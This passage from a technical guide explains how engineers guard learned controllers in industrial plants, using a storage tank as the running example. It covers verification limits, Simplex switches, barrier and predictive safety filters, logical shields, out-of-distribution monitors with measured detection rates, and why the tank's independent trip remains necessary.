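A proof about the network and the plant together applies only to the equations that model the plant. The equations in the ARCH-COMP problems are much simpler than real machines. The airplane has a mass of 1, equal moments of inertia about all three axes and no separate aerodynamic forces. The two pendulums have no friction. In most of the problems, the network receives the exact state of the plant, and its commands take effect without a valve or motor that might stick.

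Small differences in the model can reverse the result of a verification. Three tools modeled a controller that updated its command every 0.05 s, as the problem specified, and proved that it would bring a pendulum into the required range in time. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled continuous updates and found that the same controller failed. An engineer should therefore check that the timing in the model matches that of the controller to be installed.

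In the tank model, the engineer could allow the reading to differ from the true level by up to 0.1 m, and the outflow to take any value from zero upwards. The proof would then cover cancelled withdrawals and ordinary instrument error, but would be harder to complete. It would still not cover a gauge that sticks, as the gauge at Buncefield did. To include that fault, the model would have to allow the reading to be wrong by any amount. The network could then issue any command it can produce at any true level, and the engineer would again have to rely on the clamp, the restriction in the pipe and the trip.

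## Runtime guards that replace or correct unsafe commands

A fixed clamp allows the same feed whether the tank is nearly empty or nearly full. A runtime guard checks the state of the plant before passing on each command, so it can leave the learned controller's commands unchanged when the tank level is 2 m and shut off the feed at 4.14 m. Some guards replace the learned controller when the plant nears the edge of its operating envelope, and others change or block individual commands. All of them depend on a model of the plant, and some have failed in experiments because of errors in that model.

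### The Simplex architecture

Simplex began as a way to upgrade control software without stopping a factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted an improved process because the last attempt to change its control program had halted production. Running the program on several computers and following the majority does not solve this problem, because a new version has no effect if a minority of the computers run it, and one bug in it can stop the plant if a majority do.

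In a Simplex system, a new controller runs the plant while a trusted one stands by, ready to take over if the new one leads the plant towards danger. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, demonstrated the idea on an industrial process that deposits thin films from a vapour. The new controller can be a learned one, with a trusted controller that is simple enough to analyse as the fallback. A decision rule determines which of the two operates the plant.

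Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that cannot be verified and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small checker confirms that the fast program has finished in time and that its list is in order. If either check fails, the slow program sorts the list again. The result is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

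Nobody can check whether a control command, such as a valve opening of 37%, is "correct". Sha's guard therefore checks only whether the fallback controller could still handle the state that the command would produce. The guard rejects a command that might lead to instability and gives any other command "the benefit of doubt".

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight control programs. The normal one is sophisticated, and the secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal program should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

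Engineers still have to verify part of such a system. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the fallback controller or the decision rule, that both run on time, and that the fallback works correctly under every assumed fault. Partitioning the computer meets much of the first two requirements.

### States from which the fallback can recover

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller, starting immediately, can keep the plant safe under every disturbance in the design basis. The tank's fallback controller closes the feed valve, which takes 15 s, and must keep the true level below 4.4 m, where the trip might act. With a feed of 0.10 m³/s and the outlet shut, the level rises 0.15 m while the valve closes, so the region ends at a true level of 4.25 m.

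The guard has to predict the level at the next check, because waiting until the level reaches this edge would be too late. Suppose the true level is 4.249 m when the guard takes a reading. The fallback could still keep the level safe, so the guard leaves the learned controller in charge. A second later the level is 4.259 m, and by the time the valve has closed it is 4.409 m. Phan (2019) therefore defines an unrecoverable action as one that would, within one time step, take the system to a state from which the fallback cannot guarantee safety.

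For the tank, this moves the switch to a true level of 4.24 m. Subtracting the allowance for instrument error gives the 4.14 m threshold calculated earlier. A single threshold is the simplest decision rule.

The rule can use a single level threshold only because it assumes the highest feed. At a feed of 0.05 m³/s, the level would rise 0.075 m while the valve closed, and the region would extend to 4.325 m. A guard that took the flow into account could leave the learned controller in charge for longer, but it would have to examine each proposed command, because at 4.30 m the system can recover from a command to keep the feed at 0.05 m³/s but not from one to open the valve fully.

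The region becomes difficult to calculate as the number of variables grows. The pendulum studied by Nesti and colleagues has four variables, two angles and two speeds. They approximated its region with an ellipsoid and combined the variables into an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The safe controller took over when the index reached 1 and returned control when it fell to 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching, which matters because alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each controller keeps it stable on its own.

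To check the ellipsoid, the researchers simulated recoveries from points on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The safe controller recovered every time, though they acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. They also say the guard should test the predicted state, but theirs tested the current one. This was a reasonable choice for a laboratory pendulum, since computing time was limited, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recovery region, and the shortcut never caused a failure in their experiments. On a real plant, the engineer would need to show that the margin between the ellipsoid and the edge of the true region is always larger than the distance the state can move in one step.

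If the ellipsoid is too small, the fallback takes over when it doesn't need to. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues find the region using mathematical functions that separate recoverable states from dangerous ones. Other researchers calculate the region during operation, which can permit more of the learned controller's commands but leaves less time for each decision.

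### Correcting a command

Simplex takes all control away from the learned controller, even if its command was only slightly too large. A command filter leaves the controller in charge and changes only what is unsafe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function *h* of the plant's state that is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. For the tank, this can be

*h* = 4.14 − level.

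The filter permits a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The plant may approach the edge, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it has to move. With α at 0.05 per second, the remaining gap can shrink by at most about 5% each second.

The level rises at a rate equal to the net inflow divided by the tank's 10 m² area, so the condition becomes

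net inflow ≤ 10 × 0.05 × (4.14 − level).

At 3.94 m this allows 0.10 m³/s, which is the feed's maximum, so the filter has no effect below that level. It allows 0.05 m³/s at 4.04 m and no flow at 4.14 m.

The proof that the level never passes 4.14 m comes from *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025), which gives it for a computer that acts at regular intervals. If *h* is never less than a fixed fraction γ of its previous value, then after *k* steps it is at least γ*ᵏ* times its starting value, which cannot be negative. For the tank, γ is 0.95, so a gap of 0.20 m could shrink to about 0.10 m in 14 s and to 0.01 m in a minute, but never below zero.

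Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the one nearest to the learned controller's request:

minimise (*u* − *u*ₗ)², subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the valve,

where *u*ₗ is the requested command and *u* is the one that the filter sends. With a single feed, the answer is simply the smaller of the request and the limit. With two feeds, the filter minimises the sum of the two squared changes. Suppose the level is 4.04 m, the outlet is shut, and the controller requests 0.04 and 0.05 m³/s. The total is 0.04 m³/s too high. The nearest safe pair is 0.02 and 0.03 m³/s, because taking the same amount from each gives the smallest sum of squares.

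The formula limits net inflow, but the valves control only the feed. If a meter shows an outflow of 0.05 m³/s, the filter can allow that much extra feed. But if the meter sticks at this value after the customer closes the outlet, the level will settle at 4.24 m. The cautious choice is to assume zero outflow.

Taking the outflow from the learned controller's own estimate would be riskier still. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, note that safety certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable information. They prove that some exceptions are harmless under stated conditions, and propose letting a car's obstacle guard use lane markings found by a neural network.

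In their design, the guard also responds to an unsafe proposal by sending the learned component the limits that the proposal broke. The component then gets one chance to propose another action. If that is also unsafe, the guard substitutes its own. An earlier version of the system could only bring the car to a full stop. A tank guard built on this pattern would send back "no more than 0.05 m³/s in total", and the learned controller could decide which feed to reduce.

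The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α at 0.5 per second, the tank's feed would be unrestricted up to 4.12 m and then fall steeply. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial systems that uses one such number to set how strongly it intervenes. Engineers have well-established methods for calculating a set of states in which a plant can always remain, but filters that use such a set directly tend to intervene only at its boundary. The new method turns the set into a barrier function, so engineers don't have to devise one themselves. Its safety guarantee holds as long as disturbances stay within the assumed bounds.

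### Slow valves and problems with no solution

The tank formula doesn't account for any delay between a command and the change in flow. If every command takes effect 15 s late, the filter first commands a lower feed at 3.94 m, but the level reaches 4.09 m before the feed starts to fall. The level then passes 4.14 m and peaks at 4.19 m. With α at 0.5, the peak would be 4.28 m.

The trip still wouldn't act in either case, because the 4.14 m threshold allows for the feed continuing at full flow for 15 s. An engineer who trusted the formula and left out that allowance would have set the threshold at 4.29 m. With the instrument reading 0.1 m low, a simple switch at that threshold could let the true level reach 4.55 m, and the trip might act at any point above 4.4 m.

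A valve that starts to close at once but takes 15 s to finish is less of a problem. With α at 0.05, the filter never requires the flow to fall by more than 0.005 m³/s each second. A valve that steadily cuts the flow from 0.10 m³/s to zero in 15 s reduces it by 0.0067 m³/s each second, which is fast enough.

Sometimes no available command satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose the feed pump cannot run below 0.03 m³/s. At 4.12 m with the outlet shut, the condition allows at most 0.01 m³/s, so the optimisation has no solution. The engineer has to decide in advance how the system handles this case, for example by having the fallback controller stop the pump.

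*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests for plants with linear equations. The tests can establish, before operation, whether every state in a region has a command that satisfies all of the filter's conditions. The more conditions a filter has, the more likely they are to conflict. The filter in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) has to satisfy three barrier conditions at once, so its safety proof has to show that a command satisfying all three always exists.

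An optimisation program can also fail when a safe command exists. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that general-purpose programs make it hard to tell whether the calculation failed numerically or the plant has no safe command left. The paper's method finishes in a known number of steps and determines directly whether a solution exists. It does not limit how long those steps take on a particular computer, and finding a solution now does not guarantee that one will exist later.

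In *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026), a barrier filter steered a simulated quadrotor past stationary obstacles. Tight limits on acceleration could leave the filter without a solution. Even when it worked, the smallest distances to an obstacle were between 0 and 1 mm. These flights counted as safe because the barrier condition held, but the paper acknowledges that they leave little margin for sensing errors or delays. A barrier filter will use all the room its condition permits, so any margin for error has to be built into the condition.

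Filters can also wear out equipment. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can repeatedly turn the constraint on and off, an effect called chattering. On the tank, a 1 cm ripple changes the permitted flow by 0.005 m³/s when α is 0.05 and by 0.05 m³/s, half of the full feed, when α is 0.5. With α at 0.5, the valve could move back and forth with every ripple.

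### Filters that keep a safe plan in reserve

A barrier filter considers only how the next command affects *h*. A predictive safety filter looks further ahead and makes sure that there is always a safe way out. Once a second, a filter for the tank would do the following:

1. Predict the level and the valve position after the proposed command has acted for one second.
2. Search for later commands that would bring the tank from there to a safe resting state, with the feed shut and the true level never above 4.4 m.
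3. If such a plan exists, send the proposed command and store the plan.
4. If the search finds none, send the next command from the plan stored a second earlier.

The filter needs one safe plan when it starts. After that, every command it sends either comes with a new safe plan or follows the old one, so it always has a safe plan as long as the plant behaves as the model predicts. When a proposed command has no safe plan, many versions search for the nearest command that has one instead of rejecting the proposal outright.

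Because the model can include the valve's movement, the filter can use more of the tank than a fixed threshold allows. Closing the valve from half open takes 7.5 s and, if the flow falls steadily as it closes, raises the level by only about 0.02 m. The learned controller could therefore keep filling the tank until the guard's instrument read 4.27 m, a gain of 1.3 m³.

The search may take too long, especially on a small computer. The filter can follow the stored plan in that case too. Jäger and colleagues describe Simplex variants that check sequences of commands during operation and fall back on stored safe ones after a timeout. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) similarly relies on checks during operation, so the fallback controller does not have to be proven safe in advance.

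A stored plan works only if the equipment can carry it out. Every safe plan for the tank ends with closing the feed valve, so if the valve sticks, they all fail.

### Shields built from logical rules

Some safety rules concern the order of events, which a function such as *h* expresses poorly. For the tank, one rule might keep the second feed shut until a switch confirms that the first has closed. Another might keep a feed valve closed for at least a minute once it closes, which would prevent the 30-second cycling that wears it out. A shield is a guard that software generates from a simplified, finite-state model of the plant and rules like these written in formal logic.

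The software generates the shield by working backwards from the forbidden states. Suppose the engineer divides the level into bands of 0.1 m and time into steps of 10 s, so that the level rises by at most one band per step. The valve takes up to two steps to close, and the guard's reading must not enter the band that starts at 4.3 m. If the valve is open when the level is between 4.1 and 4.2 m, the level could rise two bands and enter the forbidden one even if the valve is told to close immediately. The band below is the last one where closing the valve is sure to work, so the shield blocks "open" from 4.0 m upwards.

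This is 0.14 m lower than the simple threshold, so the owner loses 1.4 m³ by using coarse bands. Narrower bands would recover most of that volume, but they multiply the number of states. A plant with ten variables, each divided into 50 bands, has about 10¹⁷ combinations, far too many to list.

The finished shield can be a table that lists the permitted commands for each state. Lookups take very little time, and for a small plant a technician could test every entry. A shield would suit the chemical reactor described earlier, which becomes dangerous if the controller feeds it while it is cold and heats it afterwards. The shield could block heating whenever the amount of unreacted ingredient exceeds a limit.

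### Choosing between them

| Guard | What the engineer must supply | What it computes in operation | What it guarantees, and on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | A fallback controller and its recoverable region | Whether the next state will be in the region | The fallback can always recover, if the region is correct |
| Barrier filter | A barrier function and a model of how commands affect it | The nearest command that meets the condition | The plant stays in its envelope, if a solution always exists and commands act as modelled |
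| Predictive filter | A model of the plant over time and a safe resting state | A safe plan to follow each command | A safe plan is always in reserve, if model errors stay within the assumed bounds |
| Shield | Logical rules and a finite model of the plant | Which commands the rules permit | The plant never breaks the rules, if it does nothing that the finite model excludes |

For a single tank, the Simplex switch is the best choice because it makes only one comparison and a technician can test it by raising the level reading. A barrier filter makes more sense where a complete takeover would disrupt production, and a predictive filter where delays are long and unused capacity is expensive. Shields suit batch processes, where much of the danger comes from doing steps in the wrong order.

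Engineers can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as the plant approaches danger. Blending gives smoother commands than switching, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the two controllers can cancel each other out. If the learned controller commanded the feed fully open and the fallback commanded it shut, an equal blend would leave it half open, which neither controller was designed to do.

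### A delivery robot with two fallback controllers

Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex guard on a wheeled robot meant to deliver parcels along pavements. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. To reduce needless takeovers, they gave the guard two fallback controllers that used the same standard path-following method with different settings. One drove at 1.0 m/s and could recover from a wider range of positions, while the other drove at up to 1.5 m/s and generally recovered sooner.

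The researchers calculated each fallback's recoverable region before operation, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop. While the robot was moving, the guard predicted where the next command would take it. If at least one fallback could recover from there, the guard let the command through. Otherwise, it switched to the last fallback that had passed this test.

In the first simulations, the robot exactly followed the equations used to calculate the regions. The researchers ran each of four set-ups 1,000 times and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in every run. The guard needed to look ahead only one control step (0.05 s), and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. With both fallbacks available, the guard could wait until the robot was on average 0.44 m off the path before intervening, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when it had only one or the other.

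The same guard failed once the robot's movement no longer matched the equations. The researchers next used a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and then the real robot. On circular paths, the largest deviations were:

| How far ahead the guard looked | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
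| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

At 0.5 s the robot appeared safe in simulation, but the real robot broke the 1 m limit three times. All three violations occurred when the guard had both fallbacks available and switched directly to the faster one. With either fallback alone, the robot stayed within 0.94 m. Adding the second fallback enlarged the recoverable region in theory but made the real robot less safe at this setting.

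Finally, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban test track while the guard used a 0.6 s lookahead. In three runs, the guard intervened about once per run and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. Three runs provide little evidence about rare failures. In the tests on circular paths, the guard took 0.03 ms on average and at most 4.1 ms to decide, well within the 50 ms available.

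The proof did not cover the longer look-ahead, so the researchers found a suitable value by experiment. They recommend adding wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits to the model so that engineers can calculate the value instead. Until then, the guarantee on the real robot depends on testing, although the part that needs testing is much smaller than a neural network. An engineer installing a guard on the tank should likewise measure how long the real valve takes to close, with real liquid in the pipe, before relying on the 4.14 m threshold.

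*Model meets reality* (2015), by UCSD's programming-languages group, describes a similar surprise. The group spent months proving that a software monitor would keep a quadcopter inside a rectangular box, then ran the code and found that a correct theorem was not enough.

### Dangers the guard does not check

A guard can also work perfectly and still miss a kind of fault it wasn't designed to detect. Tsai and Hariri (2026) showed this in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. They gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted zone, and compared several guards over 108 runs each.

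A Simplex guard that watched for collisions detected none of these faults, and the car completed its mission in 44% of runs, the same as with no guard. A guard that also predicted whether the car could still complete the mission detected 59% of the faults and raised the success rate to 73%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Simplex guard was not designed to check checkpoints, but a plant owner could easily make the same mistake of relying on a guard that doesn't cover every hazard. The tank's 4.14 m guard would not detect a learned controller overheating the contents or mixing two liquids that react. Each hazard the STPA analysis found needs its own rule or some other defence.

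### Why the tank still needs its trip

The guard uses the same feed valve as the controller. If that valve jams open, the guard can detect the rising level and command the valve to close, but the tank will keep filling. The trip has a second valve in series, so it can still stop the flow.

Smaller faults can defeat the guard too. Suppose dirt in the valve seat lets 0.01 m³/s through when the valve is nominally shut. The guard closes the valve at 4.14 m, but with the outlet shut the level keeps rising 6 cm a minute, and the fallback controller has no further action to take. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure can change how a plant behaves, so a Simplex design made for the intact plant may no longer work. They propose a more robust version that monitors for such changes, but it still has to act through whatever equipment remains.

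An owner might argue that a verified guard makes the trip redundant. If someone has proved that the level never reaches 4.4 m, a trip set at 4.5 m will never be needed, yet it costs money to maintain and occasionally stops the plant for no reason. This argument is serious because the proof may well be stronger evidence than anyone has about the trip's software.

A guard's safety proof holds only while its assumptions do, and the protection system exists for the occasions when they fail. Bansal and colleagues assume in their proof that the guard's check never approves an unsafe action, that a safe action is always available and leads to a state where another is available, and that the system stays within the conditions for which it was designed. Engineers can verify the first assumption by analysing software. The other two depend on the plant, and a jammed valve or a stuck transmitter can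 make them false at any moment, even if the guard's program is unchanged.

The owner could answer these objections by giving the guard its own transmitter, logic and valve, and making its decision a single comparison. This design would be sound, but it would be a second trip with a lower setpoint, and it would need the same testing and maintenance as the first. A predictive filter with a model of the whole plant would be far harder to justify in that role, because there is much more in it to get wrong.

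Sha and colleagues, who invented Simplex, divided a plant's states into operational states, hazardous states and mishaps, in which damage or injury occurs. They described separate safety devices, such as circuit breakers, that act when the plant leaves its operational states, and they did not present Simplex as a substitute for this protection. In the tank, the guard is meant to keep the level in the operational range, and the trip acts if the level leaves that range.

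The trip also has to work if the guard fails. A faulty guard might pass every command unchanged, so the engineer should calculate the worst-case level as though the guard were absent. With the combined feed physically restricted to 0.10 m³/s, the peak is still 4.8 m. A guard can reduce how often the trip has to act, and the credit it deserves for this depends on how often the guard fails.

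## Monitors that detect when the controller is outside its tested conditions

A runtime guard acts only when a command would take the plant too close to danger. By then, the learned controller may have been running in untested conditions for some time. A monitor examines the controller instead of its commands and is meant to detect those conditions earlier. An environment monitor checks whether the controller's inputs resemble those used in training and testing. A health monitor reads signals from inside the controller, such as a confidence value that the network calculates along with its output.

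### Normal readings in an unfamiliar combination

The simplest environment monitor stores the highest and lowest values of each input in the training data and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside that range. Suppose the tank's feed and outflow both ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 m³/s in training. A customer then cuts a withdrawal short, leaving the feed at 0.07 m³/s and the outflow at 0.03 m³/s. Both readings are in range, so the monitor raises no alarm, even though a high feed never occurred with a low outflow in the training data. The two flows rose and fell together there because the level was kept steady.

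*Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026), which deals with conventional controllers, warns that checking each quantity separately can make unacceptable behaviour look acceptable. It uses the Mahalanobis distance instead, which measures how far a set of readings lies from the training average, allowing for how much each reading normally varies and how the readings vary together. For two inputs the squared distance is

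D² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) ÷ (1 − *r*²),

where *a* and *b* are the distances of the two readings from their averages, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between them. With more inputs, the same calculation uses a matrix of all the correlations.

In this example, both flows average 0.05 m³/s in the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.01 m³/s and a correlation of 0.9. When both flows are 0.07 m³/s, *a* and *b* are both 2 and D² is 4.2. When the feed is 0.07 m³/s and the outflow is 0.03 m³/s, *a* is still 2 but *b* is −2, and D² is 80. The level is then rising by 4 mm a second and would take 160 s to go from 3.5 m to the guard's threshold of 4.14 m, whereas the monitor can raise an alarm on the first reading.

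The score can also miss some faults. If the level reading were a third input and the gauge stuck at its training average, the frozen value would look as normal as any reading can. A monitor that examined the last few minutes of readings could detect that the level reading had stopped changing, as it did at Buncefield.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Engineers usually set the threshold from scores recorded in normal operation, preferably on data not used to fit the monitor. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), for example, uses the 99th percentile, so 1% of normal samples would raise an alarm.

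If the tank's flows follow a normal distribution, a fraction e^(−*t*/2) of ordinary readings have a D² above *t*. The 99th percentile is therefore 9.2. With that threshold and one reading a second, the monitor would raise an average of 864 false alarms a day. To reduce this to one a day, the engineer has to raise the threshold to 22.7.

The higher threshold misses more faults. Suppose the outflow meter drifts and reads 0.015 m³/s too low.

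| Threshold for D² | False alarms a day | Share of faulty readings missed |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 864 | 29% |
| 22.7 | 1 | 89% |

The monitor has a new chance to detect a lasting fault every second, but because flows change slowly, consecutive readings are similar and each adds less chance of detection than an independent reading would. For the same reason, false alarms tend to come in bursts. The engineer can require, say, five high scores in ten seconds before the alarm sounds. At the fastest rise in the design basis, the tank level rises 0.1 m in those ten seconds.

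### Signals from inside the controller

Adelard lists three ways a health monitor can calculate confidence: training the network to produce a confidence value with each output, using the strength of the output signal, and checking whether the output stays stable when the input changes slightly. It warns that none of these values is a probability and that nobody should base a reliability calculation on them. A controller that reports 95% confidence may be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

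Another method is to train several networks on different samples of the same data and measure how much their outputs differ. Suppose five networks output openings of 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52% for the tank's feed valve. The average is 50% and the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points. In an unfamiliar situation they might output 10, 35, 50, 65 and 90%. The average is still 50%, but the standard deviation is 27 points. As with the distance score, the engineer records the standard deviation during normal operation and sets the threshold near the top of that range.

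Disagreement among the five networks can also reveal gaps inside the tested range where the training data was thin, but it won't reveal a mistake that all five learned from the same data. Bansal and colleagues accept that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs, but point out that these estimates give no firm guarantee of safety.

### What follows an alarm

Both kinds of monitor need a fallback to take control. Adelard expects this to be a person in most cases, because if a conventional system could do the job, the learned one would probably be unnecessary. Operators may come to ignore the alarms if false ones are frequent, as with needless trips. A fallback is easier to provide for the tank, since a PID controller can take over automatically and hold the level at 3.5 m. The PID controller should use as few as possible of the readings that set off the alarm, and the learned controller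 should return only after its scores have been normal for some time.

*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) describes such a switch for a simulated particle accelerator. A learned controller sets the strength of 22 magnets. The fallback is an optimiser that makes small adjustments and checks whether the beam improves. It is slower but needs no training. Each observation of the beam contains 16,000 numbers, too many for a simple distance score, so a neural network trained on 680,000 beam profiles first compresses them to three.

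The researchers then moved one magnet along the beamline, which had never happened in training. The distance was roughly 2 to 4 for ordinary profiles and rose to about 5 or 6 when the magnet had moved furthest, although the monitor had no direct information about the magnet's position. They conclude that a threshold between the two groups could trigger the switch to the fallback. They show this separation on a plot but do not count missed or false alarms. The fallback also starts from the learned controller's recommended magnet settings. This saves time, but those settings are suspect after a genuine alarm.

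### Measured detection rates

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight monitoring methods on a learned controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted each method to 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 runs for each of nine faults. A run lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166.

Their main measure is the chance that a reading taken during a fault scores higher than a normal reading from the same point in a run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. For seven of the faults, the table shows the method that did best on this measure. The false-alarm column uses a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty readings, and the delay column uses the one set from normal data. A delay of 334 steps means the alarm never sounded.

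| Fault | Score | False alarms | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| All readings shift suddenly | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Craft responds more strongly to everything | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Engine command sticks | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Response changes gradually | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Response changes only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

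The first row is the best evidence that monitors can detect faults that range checks miss. Shuffling leaves every individual value plausible and breaks only the relations between them. The best method, which summarised how readings had varied over a recent window, still detected it at once. Results were almost as good for two other sensor faults, added noise and readings that dropped to zero. The Mahalanobis distance did less well, averaging 0.649 over all nine faults.

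Changes in the craft itself were harder to detect. The method that scored best on most of them used several networks to predict the next state and compared the prediction with the actual state. Its threshold was the highest anomaly score seen in normal validation data, which kept false alarms down but made it very slow to raise the alarm. For the stronger response in the third row, the window method scored slightly lower (0.899) but raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297, so an engineer choosing by score alone would have picked the slower monitor.

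Small changes are harder to detect than large ones. When Mittag and colleagues reduced the severity of the stronger response from 0.8 to 0.1 on their scale, the score fell from 0.927 to 0.608. All these figures come from one controller on one simulated task. The researchers scored the runs afterwards, so no alarm changed what the craft did.

A controller can also perform well on an unfamiliar input. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), a study of robots, the Mahalanobis distance was more useful for detecting that a robot had failed or got stuck than for predicting how well it would do a task. Two controllers with similar distances performed differently at scooping rice. A monitor's detection rate alone is therefore a poor measure of its value. Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose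 measuring how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much the monitor reduces performance. For the tank, these could be the trips it prevents, the trips that still occur, and the hours the PID controller runs the plant unnecessarily.

### How far to rely on a monitor

Adelard concludes that monitors "should not be heavily relied upon" to detect inputs unlike the training data, mainly because a monitor learns what is normal from the same data as the controller. Many of the same doubts therefore apply to it. Every method assumes that the training data matches actual operating conditions. If the tank's outflow meter was already reading low when the owner recorded the data, both the controller and the monitor will learn the wrong relation between the flows. The monitor will then treat the faulty readings as normal and may raise an alarm when someone repairs the meter.

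Adelard makes a similar objection to health monitors, which are part of the controller or depend on its outputs. It recommends making the controller more robust and using the hazard analysis to examine what happens when unfamiliar inputs go undetected. It also suggests restricting the controller to conditions that are easy to check, or changing the surroundings so that unfamiliar inputs do not arise. For example, a camera system that fails in poor light may need more lamps rather than a better monitor.

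The near-perfect results of Mittag and colleagues are a reason not to dismiss monitors altogether, since a monitor can warn of faults that change the pattern of readings but that range checks would miss. It is unclear whether such results carry over from simulation to real plants. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that circulates hot sodium, adding disturbances to both. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, the classical statistical methods had a 100% detection rate for six of seven disturbances in the simulated process. On the real facility's data, detection rates fell by different amounts for different detectors, and neural networks did worst.

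The detectors that ranked higher in simulation also tended to rank higher on the real data. A simulator can therefore help an engineer choose a monitor, but the detection rate has to be measured at the plant where the monitor will operate. At one reading a second, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would mean about 86 false alarms a day on the tank.

Adelard's caution seems right for any safety argument that would fail if the monitor missed something. It matters much less when the monitor only switches the tank to a PID controller early, because the guard and the trip are still in place if an alarm is missed, and a false alarm just reduces efficiency somewhat.

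### When further training makes a monitor less useful

A monitor's measured detection rate may also stop being valid when the owner retrains the controller. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) demonstrated this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. The car's monitor used laser measurements and conventional software to detect obstacles and brake, so it resembled a guard rather than an environment monitor or a health monitor. However, the effect could occur with any monitor because it depends on which failures the controller produces.

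The researchers saved five versions of a neural network as it learned to drive. They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four sets of random numbers. In each scenario, the car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the drive and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented.

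| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Ordinary | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version drove clearly better than the second, but with the monitor on it crashed more often, by 18% in the heavier traffic. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 per km for the second version to 0.174 for the fifth. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured on the second version still held would have predicted 0.107 for the fifth, which is 39% too low.

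This happens because training removes some kinds of mistake more than others. Suppose a tank controller makes 20 dangerous mistakes a year, and a monitor catches 16 of them. Retraining removes 12 of those 16, perhaps because they were common and easy to learn from, and introduces one new mistake that the monitor cannot detect. The controller now makes only nine mistakes a year, but the monitor catches four instead of 16 and misses five instead of four. Retraining on the cases a monitor has flagged, an obvious way to improve a controller, could make this pattern more likely.

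Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their car was still crashing every few kilometres, they followed only one course of training, and their replay method prevented the monitor from causing accidents by braking needlessly. Every version of the controller was also safer with the monitor than without it, and the fifth version with the monitor was much safer than the first. But the finding means that an owner cannot measure the monitor once and afterwards test only the controller. The owner has to test the two together after every retraining, which adds to the work of renewing approval.

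The tank's trip is less exposed to this effect because the restriction in the feed pipe prevents any retrained controller from filling the tank faster than the trip can respond.

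## How often the protection system is called on and how likely it is to fail

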